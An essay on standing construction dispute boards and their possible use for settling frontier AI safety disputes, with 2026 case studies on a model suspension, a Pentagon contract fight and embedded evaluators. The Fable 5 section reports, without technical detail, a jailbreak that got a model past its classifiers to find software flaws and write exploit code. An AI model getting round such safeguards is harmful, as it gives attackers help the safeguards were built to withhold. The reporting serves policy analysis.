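# Standing joint boards for settling safety disputes during frontier AI deployment

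## What a standing dispute board is

A standing dispute board is a small panel of independent experts, usually three, whom the two sides of a long construction contract appoint when the work begins. The members read the contract, visit the site every few months and serve until the project ends. When the two sides disagree about money, time or the quality of the work, the board tries to help them settle. If that fails, it gives them a reasoned opinion or a decision while construction continues. American tunnel builders adopted the idea in the 1970s, and it later spread worldwide through development banks and standard contracts.

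Companies that make and sell advanced AI models, and the public bodies that oversee them, now face similar disputes over whether a model already in use is safe enough to stay in use. No one yet knows whether a standing board could help settle them, and nearly all the evidence on such boards comes from dam, road and tunnel projects.

### Why long contracts breed disputes

In construction, the employer commissions and pays for the work, and the contractor carries it out. They agree a price before either knows exactly what the job will involve. Jones (2024), in *Disputes Boards*, traces the resulting disputes in the United States to the 1950s, when competition for public contracts was fierce and contractors accepted thin profit margins to win them. A contractor with a thin margin has to recover every unexpected cost from somebody. Tunnels and dams were the worst cases, because nobody knows the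 rock for certain until digging starts. Tunneling Online's *DRBs in Underground Construction* attributes the disputes to contracts that allocated risk badly. The two explanations are compatible, since bad ground causes the extra cost and a badly drawn contract leaves the parties to fight over who bears it.

Much of the rest comes from clients changing their minds. For the *2024 Dispute Boards International Survey*, Nazzini and Macedo Moreira (2024), of King's College London, asked people who work with dispute boards what most often caused the disputes that reached the boards. Changes by the client came first, at 42%, followed by clients who lacked information or could not decide, at 30%. Among companies that use boards, changes by the client tied with inaccurate design information, at 36% each. The most common claim was for more time.

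*Forward Looking Dispute Resolution Through Dispute Resolution Boards* (Richman, Sabbath and Terry, 2025) puts the average construction dispute in North America at nearly $43 million and more than 15 months. According to HKA's *CRUX Insight Seventh Annual Report Press Release* (2024), disputed costs across 2,002 projects averaged about a third of capital spending. HKA is a consultancy that advises on construction claims, so its sample probably leans towards projects that went wrong.

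In these disputes, unlike most commercial ones, the parties have to go on working together. A contractor cannot easily leave a tunnel half built, and an employer cannot easily find another firm to finish it. Bates and Torres-Fowler's *Dispute Boards* describes international projects that produce hundreds or even thousands of technical disagreements. Many are too small to justify a lawsuit or an arbitration (a private hearing that ends in a binding award), but together they become a heavy burden. An employer who feels wronged will often withhold payment. The contractor then has to finance the work itself, and if the dispute drags on, it and its subcontractors may run short of cash. Leaving everything until the end of the job does little to help either side, since by then the claims have piled up and the two sides have stopped trusting each other.

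### The board and its three forms

A dispute board has one member or three. On a three-member board, the employer and the contractor commonly pick one member each, and both must agree on the third, who usually chairs. Most members tend to be engineers with long experience of similar work, and often one is a lawyer. The two sides share the cost equally. The board has only the legal powers that the contract gives it.

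A standing board is one that the parties appoint at the start. An ad hoc board forms only after a dispute has broken out, and it usually disbands once it has decided that dispute. Ad hoc boards look cheaper, but Jones points out that they form too late to help the parties avoid disputes. Both kinds are common. In the King's College survey, individuals reported 1,165 standing boards and 527 ad hoc ones, while companies reported 88 standing and 129 ad hoc. Large majorities of both groups said they preferred a standing board.

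Boards also differ in what their findings do, and here there are three forms:

- A **dispute review board (DRB)** issues recommendations, which either party may reject. This is the usual form in the United States.
- A **dispute adjudication board (DAB)** issues decisions that the parties must obey at once, even if one of them means to challenge the result. Such a decision is interim-binding: it holds until an arbitrator, a court or a settlement replaces it.
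- A **combined dispute board** normally recommends but can decide if a party asks it to. Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, as Gould (2011), in *Dispute boards*, explains, the board itself chooses between the two if the other party objects.

The difference between recommending and deciding is smaller than the names suggest. Under the Chamber's rules, a recommendation becomes binding on both parties if neither rejects it within 30 days. A party can challenge an adjudication board's interim-binding decision by giving timely notice of dissatisfaction, and Bates and Torres-Fowler warn that some losing parties then refuse to comply.

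### From the Boundary Dam to the World Bank

The first known predecessor of these boards dates from the 1960s, on the Boundary Dam north of Spokane in Washington State. The employer and the contractor each named two professionals to a "Joint Consulting Board", which made non-binding suggestions. They set it up only after problems had arisen during the work, so it was not yet a standing board in the modern sense. It had no neutral chair and could presumably have deadlocked, but by Jones's account it worked well.

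In 1972 the US National Committee on Tunneling Technology sponsored a study of how other countries ran their construction contracts. The resulting report, *Better Contracting for Underground Construction* (1974), identified litigation as a major cause of rising costs. The committee preferred arbitration to lawsuits but thought too few qualified arbitrators had time to spare. It therefore suggested two ideas, which Jones sets out. One was a panel of properly paid, full-time arbitrators who would serve for the whole life of a project and settle issues as they came up. The other was a European practice of non-binding arbitration, which worked because a firm that ignored the result damaged its own reputation. The dispute review board combines the permanence of the first with the non-binding nature of the second.

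Colorado turned to a dispute board after the first bore of the Eisenhower Tunnel, which carries a motorway under the Continental Divide, opened two years late at twice its planned cost. In December 1969 the rock began to crush the steel supports on the eastern side, and digging there stopped. Underground work then stood still for about a year while the parties argued over what to do. The state's highway department paid out around $50 million on claims. When it took bids for the second bore, on 8 August 1975, the contract provided for a review board of two engineers, Al Mathews and Charles McGraw, and a lawyer, Palmer King.

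The contrast is the field's founding story. *The Effectiveness of Dispute Boards* (Glover, 2025) retells it from a paper that King wrote after the work was over. King joked that the board's chief difficulty was having nothing to do for more than two years. Only four claims came up, all minor and none above $550,000. Bates and Torres-Fowler report that the board heard three disputes and that the parties accepted its recommendation every time.

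One tunnel cannot prove much, and the board was not the only thing Colorado had changed. The engineers who designed the second bore already knew what the mountain was like. The new contract took some of the inflation risk off the contractor. It also required the contractor to put its bid calculations in a bank deposit box, so that both sides could check later what a given price had been meant to cover. Glover, who was president of the Dispute Resolution Board Foundation, which promotes such boards, when he wrote his article, fairly credits the board with a success. But any of these other differences might have kept relations good, and nobody can now say how much the board contributed.

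The first reported board outside the United States followed in 1980, on the El Cajon dam and hydroelectric plant in Honduras. The project cost $775 million and involved a Honduran owner, an Italian contractor and a Swiss engineer. The owner had never managed a project that large. The World Bank, which was paying for part of the project, had noticed what happened in Colorado and insisted on a board. The board's recommendations were not binding, but in six years of work no dispute went to court or arbitration.

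Lenders then did the most to spread the boards. In 1995 the World Bank added review boards to its standard bidding documents and required a three-person board on projects it financed that were worth more than $50 million. The boards took over work from "the Engineer", the professional whom the employer hires to supervise a project and who had traditionally ruled first on any dispute. In a foreword to the King's College survey, the former judge Sir Vivian Ramsey writes that in some areas people had come to doubt the Engineer's independence.

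In the same year the International Federation of Consulting Engineers (FIDIC, from its French initials), which publishes the standard contracts that much of the world uses for large projects, took a different approach. Its 1995 form for design-and-build work offered a board whose decisions bound the parties at once. By 1999 such boards had become the main way of settling disputes in its new suite of contracts. In 2000 the World Bank also made its boards' recommendations binding unless an arbitrator replaced them. Binding decisions were attractive largely because a contractor who won before the board could expect payment at once and leave further argument for later. North American owners mostly stayed with non-binding recommendations, and this difference has lasted.

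FIDIC's 2017 contracts added a second task, dispute avoidance, which is the work a board does before there is any formal dispute, such as regular meetings, site visits and informal opinions. The adjudication board became a dispute avoidance and adjudication board (DAAB). All three of the main forms now require a standing board, while only one did in 1999. Under the FIDIC rules, both parties must ask for such help together, though the board may prompt them to, and its informal advice binds neither. Bates and Torres-Fowler reasonably worry that a board that has already given its view in private may find it hard to reconsider the same question with an open mind when a party refers it formally.

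James Zack Consulting reports that 2,817 projects with review boards had registered with the Dispute Resolution Board Foundation by April 2017. Boards have spread widely, but not everyone wants one. Glover cites a 2024 study of 454 projects in which parties deleted or amended the dispute board clause more often than any other part of the FIDIC contract. Bates and Torres-Fowler report that parties in the Middle East almost always delete it.

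### Outside construction

Few other industries have followed. Bates and Torres-Fowler list maritime construction, financial services, joint ventures and corporate governance agreements as areas that have experimented with standing boards, but call the practice "not widespread". They see promise wherever the parties are tied together for years and complex disputes are likely, such as in a company whose owners are deadlocked or a long-term supply contract whose price the parties must periodically reset. These are mostly suggestions, and there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

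Software projects are the closest that dispute boards have come to AI. Nazzini and Macedo Moreira defined "project" broadly enough to include software systems and digital platforms, and they write that boards have spread to software and information technology. Glover, who sat on the survey's steering committee, says more modestly that among the 4,019 boards respondents reported there were "a small number of IT projects". How those boards fared and what disputes they heard remain unclear.

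### From building sites to AI models

Three parties matter in a dispute over the safety of an AI model. The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer is the organisation that offers the model to others or uses it in its own work, and may also be the developer. The regulator is the public body with legal power over either of them. The hardest disputes concern frontier models, which are general-purpose systems among the most capable of their time. Developers add safeguards, such as filters on requests, to keep these models from giving dangerous help. Users look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past the safeguards. A typical dispute might be about how serious a newly found jailbreak is and whether the model should stay available while the developer works on a fix.

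Deploying frontier AI resembles a construction project in several ways, though this comparison is an inference and not something the construction lawyers cited above propose. The parties deal with each other for years, across successive versions of a model. Their disagreements often rest on technical facts that a judge would need months to learn but an expert who had followed the model might grasp in days. Delay is also a problem, because a model withdrawn without need loses users and income, and a model left running with a serious fault can do harm every day. But there are major differences. A construction board draws all its powers from the one contract between employer and contractor, whereas no single contract binds a developer, its many deployers and a regulator. Public bodies are parties to many construction disputes, as Colorado's highway department was, but they take part as customers.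 A regulator acts under a statute and may have no right to delegate its judgment to a panel. Most construction disputes end in a payment from one party to the other, but the people an unsafe model hurts may have no connection to any of the parties.

As of December 2026, no standing dispute board for a deployed AI model appears to exist, nor does a detailed proposal for one. The King's College survey, which stopped at the end of 2023, mentions none, though its definition would have covered such a board. Bates and Torres-Fowler's list of industries that have tried dispute boards does not include AI either.

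## Two AI deployment disputes of 2026

Without a standing board, developers and governments have dealt with disputes over deployed AI models through negotiation, government orders and lawsuits. Two disputes from 2026 show how this works, both between the US government and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. In one, the government acted as a regulator and forced Anthropic to withdraw a model that officials considered a security risk. In the other, the Department of Defense was a customer and wanted Anthropic to drop two safety limits from its contracts. The contract dispute was already in court when the other began, so bad feeling may have carried over. Two disputes between one company and one administration are also a small sample.

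### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using AI to defend software against attack. Fable 5 was for general use and had much stricter safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a particularly important one was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

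At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the software developer Willison (2026) describes running a script that sent one of the models a greeting about once a minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the order arrived.

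The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified several security flaws in software. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. It is unclear who passed the report to the government.

Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but argued that it gave an attacker nothing new. In the company's tests, less capable models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit code. In Anthropic's view, the technique had reached only the "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution.

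This is one party's account, and the Amazon report does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the tests. The account also grew. Anthropic mentioned only minor, already known flaws in the passages of its 12 June statement that Willison quotes, while the 30 June version mentions the exploit code. Still, Anthropic named the rival models it had tested, so Amazon or the government could easily have exposed a false claim, and neither seems to have contradicted it in public.

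The government published far less. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had at that point offered only spoken evidence. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the administration's stated reason was that hostile actors might jailbreak the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Amazon, which also sells access to Fable 5 through its cloud service, appears to have made no public statement.

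A reasonable official could have reached a different view from the same facts. Anthropic asked what an attacker would gain from this particular technique. An official might have worried more that somebody had got past the safeguards within days of the launch, since the next technique could expose something worse. This can only be a guess at the government's reasoning, because so little is public.

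Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, returned first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore it to a set of American organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies by Bove's count. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

No settlement agreement is public, but Anthropic described what it had changed and promised. It had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. That figure does not measure how well Fable 5 resists other jailbreaks. The classifier also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

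Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, provide staff to help test them, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and set aside computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity.

Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is accurate, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown. However, CAISI may have reached its view only after the order, and its opinion is public only through Anthropic, the company it was testing.

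Anthropic called the episode "a misunderstanding". In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*, the company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and open legal process. It warned that treating one narrow jailbreak as enough to take a model offline could "halt all new model deployments".

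The questions in the dispute, and the people who answered them, were as follows:

| Question | Kind | Who answered it, and on what evidence | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the technique get past the safeguards? | Fact | Amazon's researchers, by trying it; Anthropic agreed | By 12 June, three days after release |
| Could weaker models do the same? | Fact | Anthropic, from its own tests | First results by 12 June, a longer list by 30 June |
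| Was the bypass serious enough to withdraw the model? | Judgment | The government, on evidence it did not publish | By 12 June |
| Were the new safeguards good enough to restore it? | Judgment | The government; CAISI had tested them | 18 days after the order |
| Did export-control law permit the order? | Law | Nobody; no court appears to have ruled on it | Still open |

### Executive Order 14409 and GPT-5.6

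On 2 June, ten days before his administration acted against Fable 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which took a much gentler approach. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), the order gave federal agencies 60 days to design classified tests of how well a model can hack, with a threshold above which it would count as a "covered frontier model". They were also to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". Trump expressly ruled out any compulsory licence. The firm's summary mentions no procedure for a developer that disagrees with the government's findings.

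The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still secret and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it includes a way to settle disagreements.

OpenAI had already been affected by then. On 26 June, the same day that some organisations regained Mythos 5, it launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for the limited launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The delay lasted 12 days, and neither side appears to have published a finding that anything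 was wrong with the model.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, without explicit authority from Congress. On this view, OpenAI agreed to the request because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The timing fits, but OpenAI described the preview as part of its continuing work with the government and may have had its own reasons to cooperate. The Center harshly criticizes the administration but accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that no president should have sole control over the release of such models, and adds that secrecy makes that control easier to abuse.

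### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The older dispute began over two clauses in a contract. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. The terms of use always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The second limit meant roughly that Claude could not run weapons that kill without a person in control. For a long time the Department raised no security objection to these limits. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. This largely undisputed history comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

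In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform. The Department now wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. He also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws. Experts could test the first argument, which is mostly about how well the model works, but testing would not settle the second, which is about what the law ought to allow.

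The Department thought that a supplier had no right to decide either matter. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into all of its AI contracts. Meanwhile, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged drafts by email for three months. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Department could get an exception to a limit by calling the company in real time. He later described this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. Judge Lin's order records no evidence that Anthropic sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

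An Anthropic executive made the dispute worse by questioning a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. The news site Bot Mutiny notes press reports that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January (*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Before the Department took any action, Amodei told it that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in the operation.

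Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

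Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language, and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The Department could replace Anthropic fairly easily, unlike an employer who needs a new contractor for a half-built tunnel. OpenAI announced a deal with the Department at about the time the talks collapsed, and officials gave themselves 180 days to remove Claude from their systems. With another supplier available, the Department had less reason to compromise.

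### Two laws and two courts

The Department had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. One law, from 2010, concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Anthropic challenged its designation under that law, together with Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans, before Judge Lin in California. The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly, and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under it.

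Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, and ruled for the company on almost every claim on 27 August. She called the government's record "slim" because its whole rationale rested on a four-page memo in which Michael raised the possibility that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. By August the government had backed away from this argument. Anthropic had shown, without contradiction, that it could not access a model once the Department had installed it. The Department and its cloud providers had to test any new version before anyone could use it in operations. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

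The remaining claim was that the Department could no longer trust Anthropic, largely because the company had criticised it in the press. Judge Lin held that this was unlawful retaliation for speech and that Anthropic should have had a hearing first. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage, since other parts of the government were working with the company on an earlier Mythos model that spring. She accepted that the Department was free to buy its AI elsewhere.

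Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Department, arguing that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. This concern is serious even if Anthropic has no secret switch, because a commander needs to know in advance what a tool will do. But it better supports choosing another supplier than barring every defence contractor from doing business with Anthropic.

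The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the Department and on 8 April refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing military procurement during an active conflict. Anthropic feared that the government's combined measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

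On 25 September the court ruled for the Department by two votes to one. The majority held that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its use, whatever that person's motives. It reasoned that even if Anthropic could not alter an installed model, it shaped each new version through training, and the Department could not keep using old versions indefinitely. The majority also found that the Department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deliberate subversion and did not cover a supplier that openly enforced limits in its contract.

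The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The courts applied different definitions, and the D.C. Circuit said that it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower one. On the technology, Judge Lin stressed what Anthropic could do to an installed model, while the appeals court stressed what Anthropic could do to the next one. Technical experts would have to judge whether the Department's own tests would catch an unwelcome change in a new version, and Judge Lin noted that the government's record did not address this question. The courts' main disagreements are about why the Department acted and whether it had to act so fast.

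| Question | Kind | Who answered it, and on what evidence | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Claude reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare? | Fact | Only Anthropic, from its own training and testing | No independent answer yet |
| Can Anthropic alter or shut off an installed model? | Fact | Judge Lin: no, on Anthropic's unrebutted evidence | 171 days from the lawsuit |
| Why did the Department exclude Anthropic? | Fact | Judge Lin: to punish criticism, on officials' posts and the Michael memo. D.C. Circuit: because it refused a contract term | 171 and 200 days from the lawsuits |
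| Was the risk too great to keep using Claude? | Judgment | Hegseth, relying on the Michael memo | 7 days from the meeting of 24 February |
| Did Anthropic fit the legal definition of a risk? | Law | Judge Lin: not under the 2010 law. D.C. Circuit: yes under the 2018 law, with one dissent | 171 and 200 days |
| Should Anthropic have had a hearing first? | Law | Judge Lin: yes. D.C. Circuit: no, because the Department needed to move quickly | 171 and 200 days |

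The lawsuits concerned what the government may do to a supplier that refuses a request. Neither court had to decide whether Claude was fit to run autonomous weapons, which was half of the original dispute. At the February meeting, Hegseth wanted the military to make that decision. He did not claim that Claude was unsafe or try to show that Anthropic's tests were wrong.

A smaller disagreement in the same court record ended differently. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, whose safeguards blocked some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model suitable for the agency's work. Judge Lin found no evidence that the agency was unhappy with the result. The problem was mainly technical, because everyone involved wanted the agency to be able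 to do its job.

Both rulings remain in force. Judge Lin's decision removed the wider bans and the designation under the 2010 law, but the designation under the 2018 law still keeps Claude out of the Department's systems and its contractors' work on them. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided whether to do so when he wrote on 20 November, nearly nine months after Hegseth's deadline.

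## The case for boards that only recommend

A dispute review board would start with the kind of technical question that both courts in the Anthropic cases could leave aside, such as whether Claude was fit to run weapons. Such boards hear both sides, usually within weeks, and make a recommendation that either side may reject. By most accounts, few disputes continue after a board has heard them. The argument for these boards is that early advice from experts whom both sides chose achieves most of what a binding order would, with less resistance.

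### How a board reaches a recommendation

Contracts normally set a deadline for appointing the board, and parties often miss it. Bob Smith, a construction lawyer writing for Tunneling Online, blames the "honeymoon phase", when the parties are busy starting the job and aren't thinking about claims. He finds the delay understandable but unwise, because a board appointed early can show the parties what it is for before they need it.

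The board then meets the parties every few months and asks for a list of open issues and what has happened to each since the last meeting. Sometimes the parties have settled an issue the day before, presumably because the meeting was coming. The board may also ask each side to explain its position in two minutes, without intending to rule on it, and occasionally one side finds it had never understood the other's complaint. Smith admits that nobody has statistics on how many disputes end this way. Richman and colleagues still think the meetings are essential, and regard a board without them as little more than a non-binding arbitration panel. The parties typically treat the meetings as confidential settlement talks so people can speak freely.

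If the parties cannot agree on a fairly simple point, such as two clauses that contradict each other, they can jointly ask the board for an informal opinion. In Smith's description, each side writes about three pages, attaches a few documents and sends them to the board and the other side three to five days before a regular meeting. At the meeting, each side gets equal time, from 15 minutes to several hours, and a short rebuttal. The board asks questions, confers in private and gives its opinion aloud that day or the next morning. Both sides keep their right to a formal hearing later. Some of these disputes never reach the meeting because one party understands the other's point after reading its three pages.

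Either party can call a formal hearing on its own, and many contracts require the board to hold it within eight weeks. The parties can offer evidence without following courtroom rules and argue without filing written motions, often without lawyers. The board may also investigate for itself. It then issues a recommendation with reasons. These reasons matter more than a judge's, because the losing party will comply only if it finds them persuasive or expects a tribunal to. Often the board decides only who is responsible, and the parties negotiate the amount owed.

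Either party may then accept the recommendation, reject it or use it as a starting point for further talks. Many American government contracts require the parties to get a recommendation before going to arbitration or court.

The contract must also specify whether a later judge or arbitrator may see the recommendation. Allowing this gives the recommendation more weight, since a party that rejects it will have to explain why. But as Richman and colleagues point out, parties who know that a tribunal will read the recommendation tend to prepare for the hearing as if it were a trial, which slows the board. There is probably no way to get the full benefit of both the added weight and a quick process.

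### Why advice can end a dispute

Suppose a contractor claims $2 million because the rock was harder than it expected. Three neutral engineers who have followed the digging conclude that the contract put that risk on the contractor. The contractor may still think they are wrong, but it now has to consider how an arbitrator would rule, and the engineers' conclusion is the best available forecast. If the forecast is good, going to arbitration will probably cost a lot and change nothing.

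A board's recommendation does seem to be a good predictor of how a tribunal will rule. Richman and colleagues write that judges and arbitrators overwhelmingly tend to follow boards' recommendations. They also cite a textbook figure covering $130 billion of contracts between 1990 and 2009, in which tribunals upheld the board's findings on every project where a dispute went beyond the board. This agreement does not prove that the boards were right, because a tribunal that has read the recommendation may simply defer to it. For a party deciding whether to settle, however, the tribunal's motive hardly matters, as long as there is a tribunal that will rule on the same question and probably side with the board.

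Officials have a further reason to accept a board's recommendation. A highway official who pays a contractor $2 million may have to justify the payment to auditors, legislators and newspapers, and the opinion of three independent engineers helps to do that. Smith doubts it is enough when the sums are large. If a board recommended paying $15 million on a $20 million claim, he thinks, elected or appointed officials might well prefer to pay for arbitration as well, because nobody could blame them for obeying an award. He considers capping the claims a board may hear, for example at $500,000, but sees that parties would split or inflate their claims to get around the limit. He is more hopeful about asking the board about responsibility first and leaving the amount until later.

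A party also has to face the same three people again in a few months. If it exaggerates one claim, the board will probably be more sceptical of its next one, so a sensible party drops its weakest arguments before the hearing. The European practice of non-binding arbitration relied on a similar pressure. The argument is plausible but has little direct evidence behind it. The pressure should fade as the project nears its end, and a party may decide that one very large claim is worth losing some goodwill.

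Only some of these reasons depend on a court or arbitrator behind the board. Without one, there is no ruling to predict, and a party that dislikes the recommendation can reject it with little consequence. An official could still cite the recommendation to defend a payment, but could no longer add that a tribunal would have ordered it anyway. Parties would still fear losing credibility, and they would still benefit from hearing the other side explain itself.

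For AI, the forecast is probably the weakest of these reasons. If the Fable 5 dispute had gone to court, the judges would mainly have asked whether export-control law allowed the order and how far they should defer to the government on security. They might never have considered how much the jailbreak helped an attacker. A board of security experts could have answered that question well and still told the parties little about who would win. Cover might have mattered more, because an official who wanted to restore the model early but feared blame for any later misuse could have pointed to the board's opinion. Smith's doubt applies here too. The possible harm from a dangerous model is much larger than what is at stake in a construction claim, so a nervous official may want something stronger than advice.

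### The wish for something "more binding"

In a 2023 review in Colorado, where the Eisenhower Tunnel board had sat, interviewees wanted the process "more binding". If a contractor wins before the board but the employer rejects the recommendation, the contractor has to make the same case again elsewhere. Richman and colleagues accept that in such cases the board may only add to the expense. They also describe parties who put off going to the board, or never go, because the preparation takes too long or earlier recommendations did not convince them. Delay can also make the board less effective, since boards seem to work best before each side has spent heavily on its own investigation.

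The usual reply is that boards that only recommend are easier to agree to. An employer that would never promise to pay on a panel's order may be willing to hear the panel's opinion. The number of parties that delete or amend FIDIC's clause on binding boards offers some support for this, but the support is limited because some of those parties may not want any board.

The reply is stronger for AI regulators than for construction companies, because even a regulator that cannot delegate its decisions can nearly always take advice. An advisory board could therefore start work without a new law, and the company and the regulator would each risk little by trying it.

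The contract can also give advice more weight without making it an order. It can let a later tribunal read the recommendation, or treat silence as acceptance after a fixed period, as the International Chamber of Commerce does. It could also require a party that rejects a recommendation to give its reasons in writing, which would have been valuable in the Fable 5 dispute.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

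The nearest thing to an advisory board in AI is the embedded evaluator, an outside safety assessor who works inside a company with access like an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that AI models should improve more slowly. Embedded evaluators are the first step it proposes, because nobody can trust a company's promise to slow down unless outsiders can check it. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

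Anthropic gave the details on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. A Japanese news report by Akinai Kanehiro (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, describes the terms. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. It withheld a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the internal design of its models. Anthropic said it withheld designs because evaluators also work with other companies and might leak one by accident.

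Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier see only what a narrow study requires and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier, which has the widest access and much the same right to publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and it has the final say on what belongs in them. METR may state publicly how much access it really had.

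These are considerable rights to investigate and to speak, but they do not appear to include a right to stop a release. When Anthropic announced a similar arrangement with a consulting firm in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it wrote that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not, partly because Anthropic could take back any authority METR has. Gyges wrote a month before the terms came out, and the right to publish without approval partly answers the objection. But Anthropic invited METR in voluntarily and could presumably end the arrangement.

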